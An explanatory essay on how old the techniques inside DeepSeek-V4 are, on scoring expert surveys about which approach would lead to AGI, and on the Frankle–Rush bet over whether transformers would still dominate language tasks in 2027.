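In the first eight rounds, a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A direction of size 0.01 grows to 0.034, 0.12, 0.40 and then 1.09 in four rounds. The last two rounds use other coefficients and bring all but the very weakest directions close to 1. Keller Jordan and six colleagues published Muon on a personal website on 8 December 2024, according to the references in *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on stabilising this family of optimizers. Less than 17 months later, Muon was training most of the weights in a model with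 1.6 trillion parameters.

### How firm are the shares?

Ten parts is a small sample, and someone else might choose different ones. If we add seven of the many smaller techniques DeepSeek names (the AdamW optimizer, multi-query attention, hash routing, attention sinks, a newer way to balance the experts, on-policy distillation and DeepSeek's earlier sparse attention), 7 of the 17 specific versions (41%) were published at least three years ahead, and 6 (35%) at least five years ahead. RoPE makes the five-year cutoff by four days, hash routing misses it by about six weeks, and on-policy distillation misses the three-year cutoff by less than two months. With so few parts and several dates so near the cutoffs, the shares can't be stated much more precisely than "somewhat under half."

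The gap between the two columns matters more. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka noted how similar DeepSeek-V3 is in structure to GPT-2, from 2019, and wondered whether the field had mostly been polishing the same foundations. The broader dates support this view, since all ten techniques were in print by early 2020. Whether that helps a safety researcher depends on her work. Someone who spent 2021 studying how information travels along residual connections would find four mixed streams in DeepSeek-V4 where she expected one. Her general ideas might still apply, but her software would probably need changes.

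Five of the six versions younger than three years came from DeepSeek, and the sixth is Muon, which did not. So another company's model of the same date might share the old parts and have different new ones. But young techniques also spread quickly between open-weight developers. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counted 14 catalogue entries that use the sparse attention DeepSeek introduced in 2025, 13 of them from other developers. Muon has also spread, and developers are already modifying it. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reported better results from applying Muon separately to each attention head, as the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had found.

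### Why count backwards?

Anyone who compiles a list of past waits, as Wissner-Gross did, has to choose the techniques and may favor slow, famous ones because they make better stories. The compiler also has to choose an end date for each technique, which others can dispute. Starting from a model avoids both choices, because the list is the model's components and the only end date is its release. The list then includes components such as Muon and RMSNorm, which would not usually be counted as historic breakthroughs. It also shows how much a planner could have known at a given date. Four of the ten specific versions had been published by April 2023.

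The choice of how broadly to define a technique doesn't go away, though. The broader techniques in DeepSeek-V4 are 17.7 years old on average, very close to Wissner-Gross's 18, while the specific versions average 3.4 years. (The first figure is partly a coincidence, because three very old entries account for almost two thirds of the total.)

A more serious limit is that component ages cover only the techniques that succeeded. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern keeps a bibliography of more than 90 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, on how to stop the computation needed for attention from growing with the square of the text's length. By mid-2023, Gwern had concluded that none of the variants had replaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. DeepSeek-V4's attention compresses earlier context, attends to selected entries, and keeps a local window. All three ideas were on the list in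 2023, but so were recurrent memories, low-rank approximations, random projections, retrieval from a database and many others.

Published results wouldn't have narrowed the list much either. Gwern pointed to a 2021 comparison of transformer modifications that found smaller gains than the inventors had reported, perhaps because they had tuned their own versions more carefully. So the 40% is the share of DeepSeek-V4 that someone could have studied three years ahead if she had somehow known which techniques to choose.

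### The slow component

Mixture of experts took longer than anything else in the table to reach general use. In an ordinary transformer, each attention layer feeds a second layer that processes every token with the same weights. A mixture of experts replaces this second layer with many smaller networks and a router, which scores the experts for each token. The output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where x is the representation of the token, Eᵢ is the output of expert i, gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the selected experts. Most of V4-Pro's layers select 6 of 384 experts for each token and add one shared expert that always runs. The model therefore uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any one token, or about 3%.

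Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described mixtures of experts in 1991. They trained several small networks together with a gating network, which learned to divide a task, such as telling vowels apart, among them. Every expert ran on every training example, so making the network bigger by adding experts increased the computation roughly in proportion.

The cheap way came in January 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the sparsely gated layer. It ran only a few experts per input out of as many as thousands, and their largest model had 137 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as GPT-2 would have two years later. They had to deal with a vicious circle, because a router that slightly prefers one expert gives it more practice, which makes it better and more popular still. They added a penalty for uneven use. Their experts sat between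 LSTM layers, and the system scored 26.0 on the same English-to-German test on which the transformer scored 28.4 five months later, without any experts. (Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper too, and then wrote the ones that introduced multi-query attention and SwiGLU. Watching a few productive people might have beaten reading the whole literature, though it is easy to say so now.)

In January 2021 William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer combined the two ideas in the Switch Transformer, simplifying the routing to one expert per token. Their models trained up to seven times faster than comparable ordinary transformers on the same hardware, and the largest had 1.6 trillion parameters, the same total as V4-Pro five years later. Few developers had followed by mid-2023, when only one of the ten large language models that Cottier and colleagues examined, Huawei's PanGu-Σ, relied on sparse experts.

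Mixture of experts came into general use in 2024 and 2025. Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, a capable mixture of experts, in December 2023. Google's Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek's V2 and V3 followed in 2024, but Meta's largest model that year, Llama 3.1, still used all 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in 2025, and the largest open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and OpenAI used it too, so 2025 is the best estimate for when it became dominant. Of the 93 entries dated 2026 in Raschka's catalogue, 71 (76%) use mixture of experts, including all 28 models with at least 500 billion parameters, and the largest model without it has 33 billion parameters.

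The wait was therefore 34 years from the 1991 paper, eight from the 2017 sparsely gated layer and four from the Switch Transformer. The 2017 date best fits the definition of first appearance, because the modern technique depends on running only a few experts. The 2017 system also beat strong earlier results in translation and language modelling, so 2017 is arguably the date of first demonstration too. Mixture of experts then took eight years to spread, whereas convolutional networks and RLHF each spread within about a year of a convincing success.

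Scale is one likely reason, since two of the studies that Forethought cites found that the advantage of a mixture of experts grows with training compute. Another is memory, because a mixture of experts does less arithmetic but still has to keep every expert in memory, usually across many chips that have to send tokens back and forth. That trade-off is poor for a laboratory with one small cluster but much better for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

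Training is also still unstable. DeepSeek reported sudden jumps in the loss while training V4 and traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. It fixed this by choosing experts with a slightly out-of-date copy of the network's weights whenever a jump occurred. Training ran about 20% slower while the fix was on, but it was needed so rarely that the overall slowdown was negligible. DeepSeek also capped the values inside SwiGLU, and wrote that it did not fully understand why either measure worked. If a company with that much experience was still improvising in 2026, it isn't surprising that most developers held off in 2021.

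### An earlier attempt at the same count

Cottier and colleagues tried to determine which companies were leading AI research, partly through a systematic version of the exercise above. They took a list of innovations from a 2023 survey of large language models, including training methods, prompting methods and parts of the architecture. For each innovation, they looked for the earliest paper that introduced it, searching the works that the survey or the model papers cited directly or indirectly. Then they read the papers on the ten models and recorded which innovations each model used.

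They counted 26 innovations that came at least partly from industry and appeared in at least one of the ten models. Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models used Google's innovations 55 times in total, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. On average, an innovation from these three companies appeared in about four of the ten models.

Cottier and colleagues didn't calculate the innovations' ages, but their list makes it possible. On their cut-off date, 1 June 2023, 22 of the 26 innovations (85%) were at least three years old, 13 (50%) were at least five, and none was ten. The three-year share is about twice that for the specific versions in DeepSeek-V4. Part of the difference is probably because the survey covered techniques that other people had already noticed, whereas a developer's own report also describes techniques the developer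 has just invented. The survey also counted an innovation even if only one of the ten models used it. The ages are measured at the cut-off date, but some of the models came out in 2021, so the innovations were younger when those models used them.

The zero at ten years is mostly a result of the selection rules, which exclude the oldest techniques. The published list leaves out innovations that came only from universities, such as the Adam optimizer of 2014. Cottier and colleagues also dropped weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, because they could trace it back to work from the 1940s and couldn't settle on an origin. Both exclusions make sense in a study of companies.

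They found at least three possible origins for pre-normalization, which moves the normalization step to the start of each layer, because the papers that used it credited different predecessors. They left out restarting a training run from an earlier point after the loss jumps, since they suspected that many developers did it without saying so. They called their choice of innovations, origins and models somewhat arbitrary. How they divided techniques into entries could alone shift the figures a lot, since they listed the transformer, its encoder-decoder form, its decoder-only form and its original positional encoding separately.

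### Recurrent layers come back

Recurrence has returned in hybrid language models, which keep some attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent or state-space layers. By 2019 the transformer had displaced recurrent networks from the leading language models, and recurrence could reasonably have been considered obsolete.

The replacement layers keep a fixed-size memory as they process the text. In Gated DeltaNet, the most common kind in Alibaba's Qwen models, the memory stores values under keys. When a new token arrives, the layer reads what the memory already holds under that token's key and writes only the difference between that and the new value, while a gate lets older content fade. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but the memory can't hold everything. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that such layers become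 faster than standard attention at about 8,000 tokens.

In *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI examined what each kind of layer is good at by comparing its 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with a hybrid it had trained on closely matched data with a similar recipe. The hybrid's loss was about 0.04 lower on nouns, verbs and other content words, so it gave the correct word a probability about 4% higher on average. The gap was around 0.02 on words like "the" and "of", and it shrank towards zero when the next token was part of a long passage repeated from earlier in the text, because attention can look up the exact wording. In a separate test with smaller models, a network with no attention did worse at repeating text than both a transformer and a hybrid, which is a good reason to keep a few attention layers.

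Smaller hybrids came first. Zamba2, from 2024, has versions with 1.2 to 7 billion parameters. The largest has attention in only 13 of its 81 layer positions, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka considered Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-Next the first prominent hybrid close to a company's flagship. Gated DeltaNet was less than a year old when Qwen3-Next came out, although an ancestor from 2021 was already in Gwern's bibliography.

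Linear attention's return had a setback in 2025, when the Chinese company MiniMax went back to regular attention after using a linear variant. Raschka reported in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that, according to MiniMax, linear attention had worked on ordinary prompts but lost accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Moonshot AI still released Kimi Linear in October 2025, and later built its much larger Kimi K3 on the same kind of layer.

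| Model (2026) | Developer | Recurrent or similar layers | Attention layers | Recurrent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B (February) | Alibaba | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Ling 2.5 (February) | Ant Group | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | Nvidia | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Solar Open 2 (July) | Upstage | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Moonshot AI | 69 | 24 | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | Z.ai | 34 | 11 | 76% |
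| Ling 3.1 Flash (October) | Ant Group | 63 | 9 | 88% |

These layer counts come from Raschka's catalogue and leave out the separate expert layers that Nvidia places between the others. Of the catalogue's 93 entries for 2026, 24 (26%) are hybrids with recurrent, linear-attention or state-space layers, as are seven (25%) of the 28 models with at least 500 billion parameters. The share of hybrids among all entries rose from 18% between January and June to 33% between July and November, but some of that rise comes from models that are retrained versions or copies of another developer's hybrid. Ember-1, for example, is a version of Kimi K3 with shorter reasoning. The catalogue covers mostly open-weight models, so it may miss hybrids that closed developers use without disclosing them.

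Hybrids of recurrent and attention layers are well established but not dominant. Whether they still count as transformers depends on the definition, and the parties to at least one bet have had to settle on one. For each token of text, the hybrid Kimi K3 stores 27 kibibytes of keys and values, compared with about 69 for the attention-only Kimi K2.6. Compressed attention is a competing approach, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses it to store less than 10 kibibytes per token without any recurrent layers. Z.ai used recurrent layers for most of GLM-5.3-Flash in August, then released the larger GLM-5.4 in November with attention in every layer.

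## Surveys that asked which approach would lead to AGI

All ten broad techniques behind DeepSeek-V4 were in print by early 2020, along with many others that never caught on. A safety researcher deciding which ones to study could have asked AI experts. Several groups did ask experts between 2009 and 2025, usually about which approach would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It is hard to mark any of the experts' answers right or wrong, for reasons that depend on how forecasts are scored.

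### Scoring a forecast among several options

A forecaster who faces several options gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Once one option has turned out to be right, her Brier score is

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is her probability for option i, oᵢ is 1 for the right option and 0 for every other, and the sum covers all the options. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain of a wrong option scores 2, the worst possible result. The log score uses only her probability for the right option:

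log score = −ln p(right option)

Lower is again better, although some people reverse the sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score. The two scores differ most in how they treat misplaced certainty. A forecaster who gave the correct option zero probability gets an infinite log score but a Brier score of at most 2.

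Under both rules, a forecaster can expect her best score by reporting what she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls such rules proper. If she thinks neural networks have a 70% chance of beating logic-based systems and reports 70%, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.42. Claiming to be certain makes it 0.60, and reporting 50% makes it 0.50. A cruder rule might score her as one minus the probability she gave to the right option. Under that rule she would expect 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by claiming to be certain, so exaggerating would improve her expected score.

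A score should also be compared with a baseline. The simplest is an even spread, the forecast of someone who knows only the list of options. With n options, an even spread has a Brier score of 1 − 1/n and a log score of ln n, whichever option wins. Those scores are 0.5 and 0.69 for two options, and 0.667 and 1.10 for three. A Brier score of 0.6 is therefore worse than an even spread on a two-way question but slightly better on a three-way one.

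In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, polled people at its conference on machine intelligence. One question was how probable it was that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at Jeopardy! the following month. The median answer, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), was 64.5%. Watson won, so the median has a Brier score of 0.25, half the score of an even split between winning and losing. The most confident participant, at 90%, scored 0.02, and the least confident, at 30%, scored 0.98. The clear outcome makes these forecasts easy to score, but a single question can't separate skill from luck.

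They are beyond dispute because the two outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, the participants gave probabilities, and the result was public within weeks. A carefully worded question about the route to AGI can also have exclusive options and ask for probabilities, but it is much harder to establish which option was correct. In 2011 AGI looked decades away, and people disagreed about what would count as AGI and how to classify the methods behind it.

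### Integrative designs and artificial brains

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference held in Washington DC in March 2009 for researchers who wanted to build general AI. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research. The survey listed eight options for the first AGI's software. Seven were single approaches: probability theory, neural networks, logic that handles uncertainty, programs that evolve, a huge store of facts entered by hand, nonlinear dynamics and mathematical theory. The eighth was an integrative design that combined several approaches.

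*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full write-up of the survey, reported that a majority of respondents favoured an integrative design. Probability theory had the most supporters of any single approach, but no single approach had strong support from more than a few people.

Whether the majority was right depends on what counts as an integrative design. Frontier models combine many techniques, and the leading ones also run code and use search engines, so a supporter of integrative designs could claim success. A critic would reply that attention, normalization and mixture of experts are all parts of a single neural network, whereas people at AGI-09 probably had in mind separate modules for logic, learning and so on. The integrative option was a safe forecast because it contained all the others, but it would have given very little guidance to a safety researcher,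 who would still have had to study every approach on the list and the ways of combining them.

The participants' views on money look worse in hindsight. Most doubted that a massive increase in funding would achieve much, and many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes in its summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, that imagining an extra $100 billion (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typo) moved their predicted dates by only a few years. GPT-4, which did well on exams far harder than the survey's third-grade test, took vastly more computing power than anyone was using in 2009. One participant came closer to what happened, remarking that advances in language processing might let a program pass the third-grade test without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

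Even the milestones with dates are hard to score. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, but the interviewers had encouraged participants who asked what kind of test counted to think of a one-hour conversation instead, because chatbots might cheat their way through a five-minute one.

FHI's 2011 poll offered fewer options and asked respondents to circle the most likely one. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked how similar the first such system would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, eight chose whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a biological brain in software. Twelve chose a design substantially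 inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird.

To see how scoring would work, treat the shares of the vote as probabilities of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. If the first human-level system turns out to be brain-inspired, the Brier score is

(0.25 − 0)² + (0.375 − 1)² + (0.375 − 0)² = 0.594

| If the right answer is | Brier score of the vote | Brier score of an even spread | Log score of the vote | Log score of an even spread |
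|---|---|---|---|---|
| brain emulation | 0.844 | 0.667 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| brain-inspired | 0.594 | 0.667 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| completely artificial | 0.594 | 0.667 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

So the vote would do about 11% better than an even split if either of the two more popular options is right, and worse by more than that if brain emulation is right. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the result was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. If the three options had been equally popular among experts in general, a sample of 32 would be at least this uneven about 60% of the time.

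A better reason not to take the 0.594 seriously is that it is a share of votes rather than a probability, since each person circled only one option. If all 32 had given a brain-inspired design a 40% chance and the other two options 30% each, all 32 would have circled the brain-inspired design, and the "forecast" would have been 100%. The same form asked for the probabilities that industry, academia or the military would reach AGI first, so the participants could presumably have given probabilities for this question too.

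It is also unclear which of the two popular options describes the transformer. Neural networks were originally modelled on brain cells, but the transformer's designers chose its parts because they worked well and ran fast on GPUs. The score is the same either way, because both options got the same number of votes, but a safety researcher would have wanted to know which one to prepare for.

How the options are divided also affects how knowledgeable the participants look. Suppose that Sandberg and Bostrom had offered only "brain emulation" and "anything else", and that people had voted accordingly, 8 to 24. If "anything else" is right, the Brier score is 0.125, against 0.5 for an even spread. That is an improvement of 75%, instead of 11% with the original options, although the participants' beliefs are the same.

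The answers to another question on the form are probably better evidence of what people expected. Respondents gave a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Ten of the 24 listed answers involved emulating a brain or matching an animal such as a rat, a dog or a monkey. None of the 24 mentioned a program that had learned from a huge amount of text.

### Seventeen boxes to tick

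In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger and more varied group between November 2012 and May 2013. They got 170 responses from 549 invitations: 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 from two AGI conferences, 26 from members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and 29 from the field's 100 most cited living authors. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could tick any number of research approaches that "might contribute the most" to it.

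| Approach | Ticked by | Approach | Ticked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Other methods known to at least one investigator | 23.7% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
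| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Robotics | 4.1% |
| Other methods, completely unknown | 32.5% | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | | |

The percentages add up to about 473, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. A Brier score needs exactly one right option, but here several can be right. If a neural network trained on a huge dataset with fast hardware reaches the goal, three boxes will have been correct. Dividing every figure by 4.73 would make the total 100% but would give the most influence to the respondents who ticked the most boxes. The options are also different kinds of things, since cognitive science is an academic field and hardware is a resource.

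Some people seem to have read the list loosely. About 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two ticked "never" when next asked for the year by which such a system would have a 10% chance of existing.

Müller and Bostrom put the question about approaches first partly to make respondents think about what the system would involve before giving dates. They also wanted to know whether respondents who favoured a particular approach expected AI sooner or later than others did, and found no relevant correlation. They weren't trying to forecast techniques, and they called the options an eclectic mix whose details didn't matter much.

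The answers still show what respondents thought just as AlexNet appeared. The first invitations went out in November 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Neural networks ranked fourth out of 17 options, so they were not a fringe idea, but about 60% of respondents didn't tick them, even though they had nothing to lose by doing so. The most cited authors, who were invited in May 2013, did not differ significantly from the other groups on this. They may not have heard of AlexNet, or may have thought that labelling photographs had little to do with doing most human jobs.

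Between 35% and 40% of respondents ticked each of neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. In hindsight, the three together fairly describe how engineers built AlexNet and later GPT-3. From the percentages alone, anywhere from zero to about 60 people could have ticked all three, but Müller and Bostrom put the raw data online, so somebody could count them. A person who ticked all three in 2012 would have had a decent idea of what to study, but would not have known about the transformer, or even about attention for translation, which came out in 2014.

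A third of respondents expected a completely unknown method to matter, and that gap also makes it hard to judge whether they were right. They were right if a technique is defined narrowly, because nobody had yet published the transformer, but a broad definition would include its foundations, which had been in print for decades. Respondents could tick both boxes, so the same person could have been right on both counts.

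The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results as much as the questions do. None of the most cited authors ticked whole brain emulation, but 46% of the AGI conference group did, and they accounted for about two thirds of the ticks it received. If fewer AGI conference participants had been invited, brain emulation would have finished near the bottom. Rankings also differed between surveys. Probability theory ranked first among single approaches in 2009, but Bayesian nets, a standard method for reasoning with probabilities, came last in this survey. The samples and wording differed too much to tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

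Refusals may also have skewed the sample. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, declined to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, too few to show how the missing experts would have answered.

### Scaling up "current approaches"

After nearly a decade of success for deep learning, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study, suggested that its dominance might be coming to an end. The report argued that researchers would probably need a mixture of general learning methods and more specialised ones. ChatGPT came out the following year, and deep networks have since become more dominant. The report said only that the change "may" be coming and gave no probability, so its forecast can't be scored.

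The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted a survey for a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Around a fifth of all respondents were students. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

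The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the total was about 260. People who choose to answer questions about AGI might also have stronger views on it than their colleagues.

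A larger problem is that the meaning of "current approaches" is unclear, and journalists reported the same survey in at least three ways. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the phrase to language models in its headline. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* took it to mean adding computing power and data to current models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from *Nature* in November 2025, presented the question as whether neural networks alone would be enough.

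To see how much the reading matters, suppose that a future AGI had the same design as DeepSeek-V4, only much larger.

| Meaning of "current approaches" | Would scaling current approaches have produced it? |
|---|---|
| Existing models with more computing power and data | Not entirely, since DeepSeek also changed the attention and the connections between layers |
| Language models | Yes |
| Neural networks alone | Yes, unless programs that check answers during training count as a separate ingredient |
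| Techniques published by March 2025 | Yes for all ten broader techniques, but for only eight of the ten specific versions |

The approaches were also changing while the panel's 24 members wrote the report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. In that period OpenAI released o1 and DeepSeek published R1, which the chapter on reasoning cites. Respondents who took "current approaches" to mean training ever larger models to predict text were answering a different question from those who included reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

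A related question in the survey has the same problem. Of those who answered about reasoning, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logical relationships instead of learned weights. But it is unclear how to measure half. A model with a trillion parameters that writes and runs a short program is almost entirely neural by size. Scientific American, however, counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic, and says a language model can combine the neural and symbolic traditions by writing and running Python to solve problems. By that standard, many of today's leading models already combine them.

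Supporters of combining neural networks with symbolic methods argue that neural networks can't reliably apply general rules to new situations. A student at MIT trained a combined system to answer questions about objects in a picture, using a tenth of the 700,000 examples that a purely neural system would have needed. Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" favours methods that improve with computing power, told *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts was probably a mistake. If an AI system that writes and runs its own programs reaches AGI, the result will fit what both sides expected.

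### Since March 2025, and what would settle the question

No AI system has yet matched people across most cognitive work, so nobody has proved the 76% wrong. But developers have made a lot of progress with techniques that were already in use when AAAI published its report, especially large transformers trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

That should make people less confident that existing methods are near their limit in reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel also listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Getting better at problems with checkable answers does not address most of these.

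Narrower questions are easier to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If AI solves one by then, the optimistic quarter will have a Brier score of 0.07 and the sceptical quarter 0.98. If it doesn't, their scores will be 1.31 and 0.18.

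O'Donovan and colleagues would object to scoring AI researchers at all, because they argue that surveys asking for predictions hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. They prefer surveys like AAAI's, which ask researchers to reflect on their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives their view some support, noting that experts have no track record of predicting AGI in particular and that different framings of a question produce substantially different answers. But someone who plans five years of safety work around an expected architecture is relying on a prediction, and she can't tell how much weight to give experts' predictions if nobody can ever check them.

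AAAI could make its question scorable by adding a list of the techniques that counted as current in March 2025, a test for AGI and a deadline. Respondents could then choose probabilities for three mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case: the first AI system to pass the test by the end of 2035 uses only listed techniques; the first to pass by then uses at least one technique that isn't on the list; or no system passes by then. Probabilities are needed because "unlikely" might mean 5% to one person and 35% to another. Without a deadline, the absence of AGI would never count for or against people who doubt scaling.

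Someone would also have to inspect the first system to reach AGI. If it came from a laboratory that keeps its designs secret, the public could know that AGI had arrived without knowing which techniques it used. The list would cause arguments too, because a developer can nearly always describe a new kind of attention as a variant of an old one. A survey can leave such details vague, but people who bet money on the answer usually have to agree on them first.

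## A wager on the transformer and other named forecasts

By October 2022, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush had agreed to bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle, who was chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that helped customers train their own models, bet that it would. Rush, who taught at Cornell Tech and worked at the AI company Hugging Face, bet that it wouldn't. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition they agreed on.

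The bet is much better than a question about "current approaches" because it has a date and only two outcomes. But it leaves open what "Transformer-like" means and which benchmarks count.

### Why they took their sides

In *Podcast episode* (2022), Rush told the linguist Chris Potts why he had bet against the transformer. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that nothing important had changed in their core structure, and he wondered whether that would still be true five years later. He made the bet partly because a state-space model called S4 was doing well on some tasks. He also wanted to believe that somebody like Albert Gu, who had worked on S4 with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new.

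In the same conversation, four years before the deadline, Rush said publicly that he expected to lose. Companies have to secure computing power and build software years before they train a very large model, so they avoid major design changes. Chips designed around the transformer then entrench it further. Anyone who scored forecasters by the side they took would wrongly record Rush as expecting the transformer to be displaced.

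Frankle's main argument was historical. In the 2023 Latent Space podcast *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, he said that fundamental improvements in architecture are hard to find, that recurrent networks had lasted for decades, and that vision transformers still hadn't replaced convolutional networks. The transformer had already lasted six years, so expecting another four seemed reasonable. He returned to the subject in a 2024 podcast interview with Jacob Effron, *Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely*. According to TubeGraph's summary of that interview, he said it had taken roughly a generation to get from LSTMs to transformers, and he thought it "ahistorical" to expect something to suddenly overtake the transformer.

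This argument is good, but it conflates staying in use with staying dominant. Recurrent networks were used for decades, yet the transformer displaced them in machine translation in about a year. The wager is about dominance, and the closest precedent is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition for at least seven years. If the transformer became dominant among leading language models in 2019, Frankle needed it to remain so for nearly eight years.

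### Less than four weeks to go

As of early December 2026, Frankle looks almost certain to win. The leading models with published designs are transformers, or hybrids that keep some attention layers. In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) described the transformer as the most dominant family of algorithms, even though the company hopes its unconventional chips will eventually give rise to a new breed of models.

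Many people are looking for a successor to the transformer. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google in June to lead architecture research at OpenAI. 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a Chinese news report, described a growing consensus in the industry that the next generation can't just be a larger transformer. For Rush to win the wager, a successor would have to lead on most language benchmarks by New Year's Day, and nobody has announced one that does. The remaining possibility is that a laboratory has already dropped attention in secret, in which case Rush would have won without either bettor knowing.

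A dispute over hybrids is more likely. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in March that hybrids looked like a trend that everyone adopts at once, and traced the interest in them to December 2023, when Mamba, a state-space model, was getting a lot of notice. So the line of research that Rush bet on did reach large models, but as a component alongside attention.

It is unclear whether a hybrid would count as "Transformer-like". Abhinav Venigalla, one of Frankle's colleagues at MosaicML, remarked in 2023 that much of the bet depended on what counts as attention. A Manifold user who asked Rush about mixture of experts reported that it counts as long as the experts are transformers. The page shows no similar ruling on hybrids.

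Another Manifold question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, shows how arbitrary a ruling could be. It stood at 44% in February 2026. A hybrid qualifies only if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters used to move information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but state-space layers don't. About three quarters of the relevant layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention, so it would pass. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a similar proportion of state-space layers and would probably fail. Yet Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, from Gu's research group, argues that linear attention and state-space layers resemble each other much more than they resemble standard attention. On that view, there is little reason to pass one model and fail the other.

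Frankle has the stronger case, because "Transformer-like" is a loose phrase and every prominent hybrid still uses some standard attention. Stricter wording would have made the bet closer. *The End of Transformers?* (2025), a survey of alternatives, considered whether the dominance of "pure-attention transformers" might soon be challenged. Hybrids already challenge it among open-weight models, where they make up about a quarter of those catalogued in 2026.

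### 98% on one site, 56% on another

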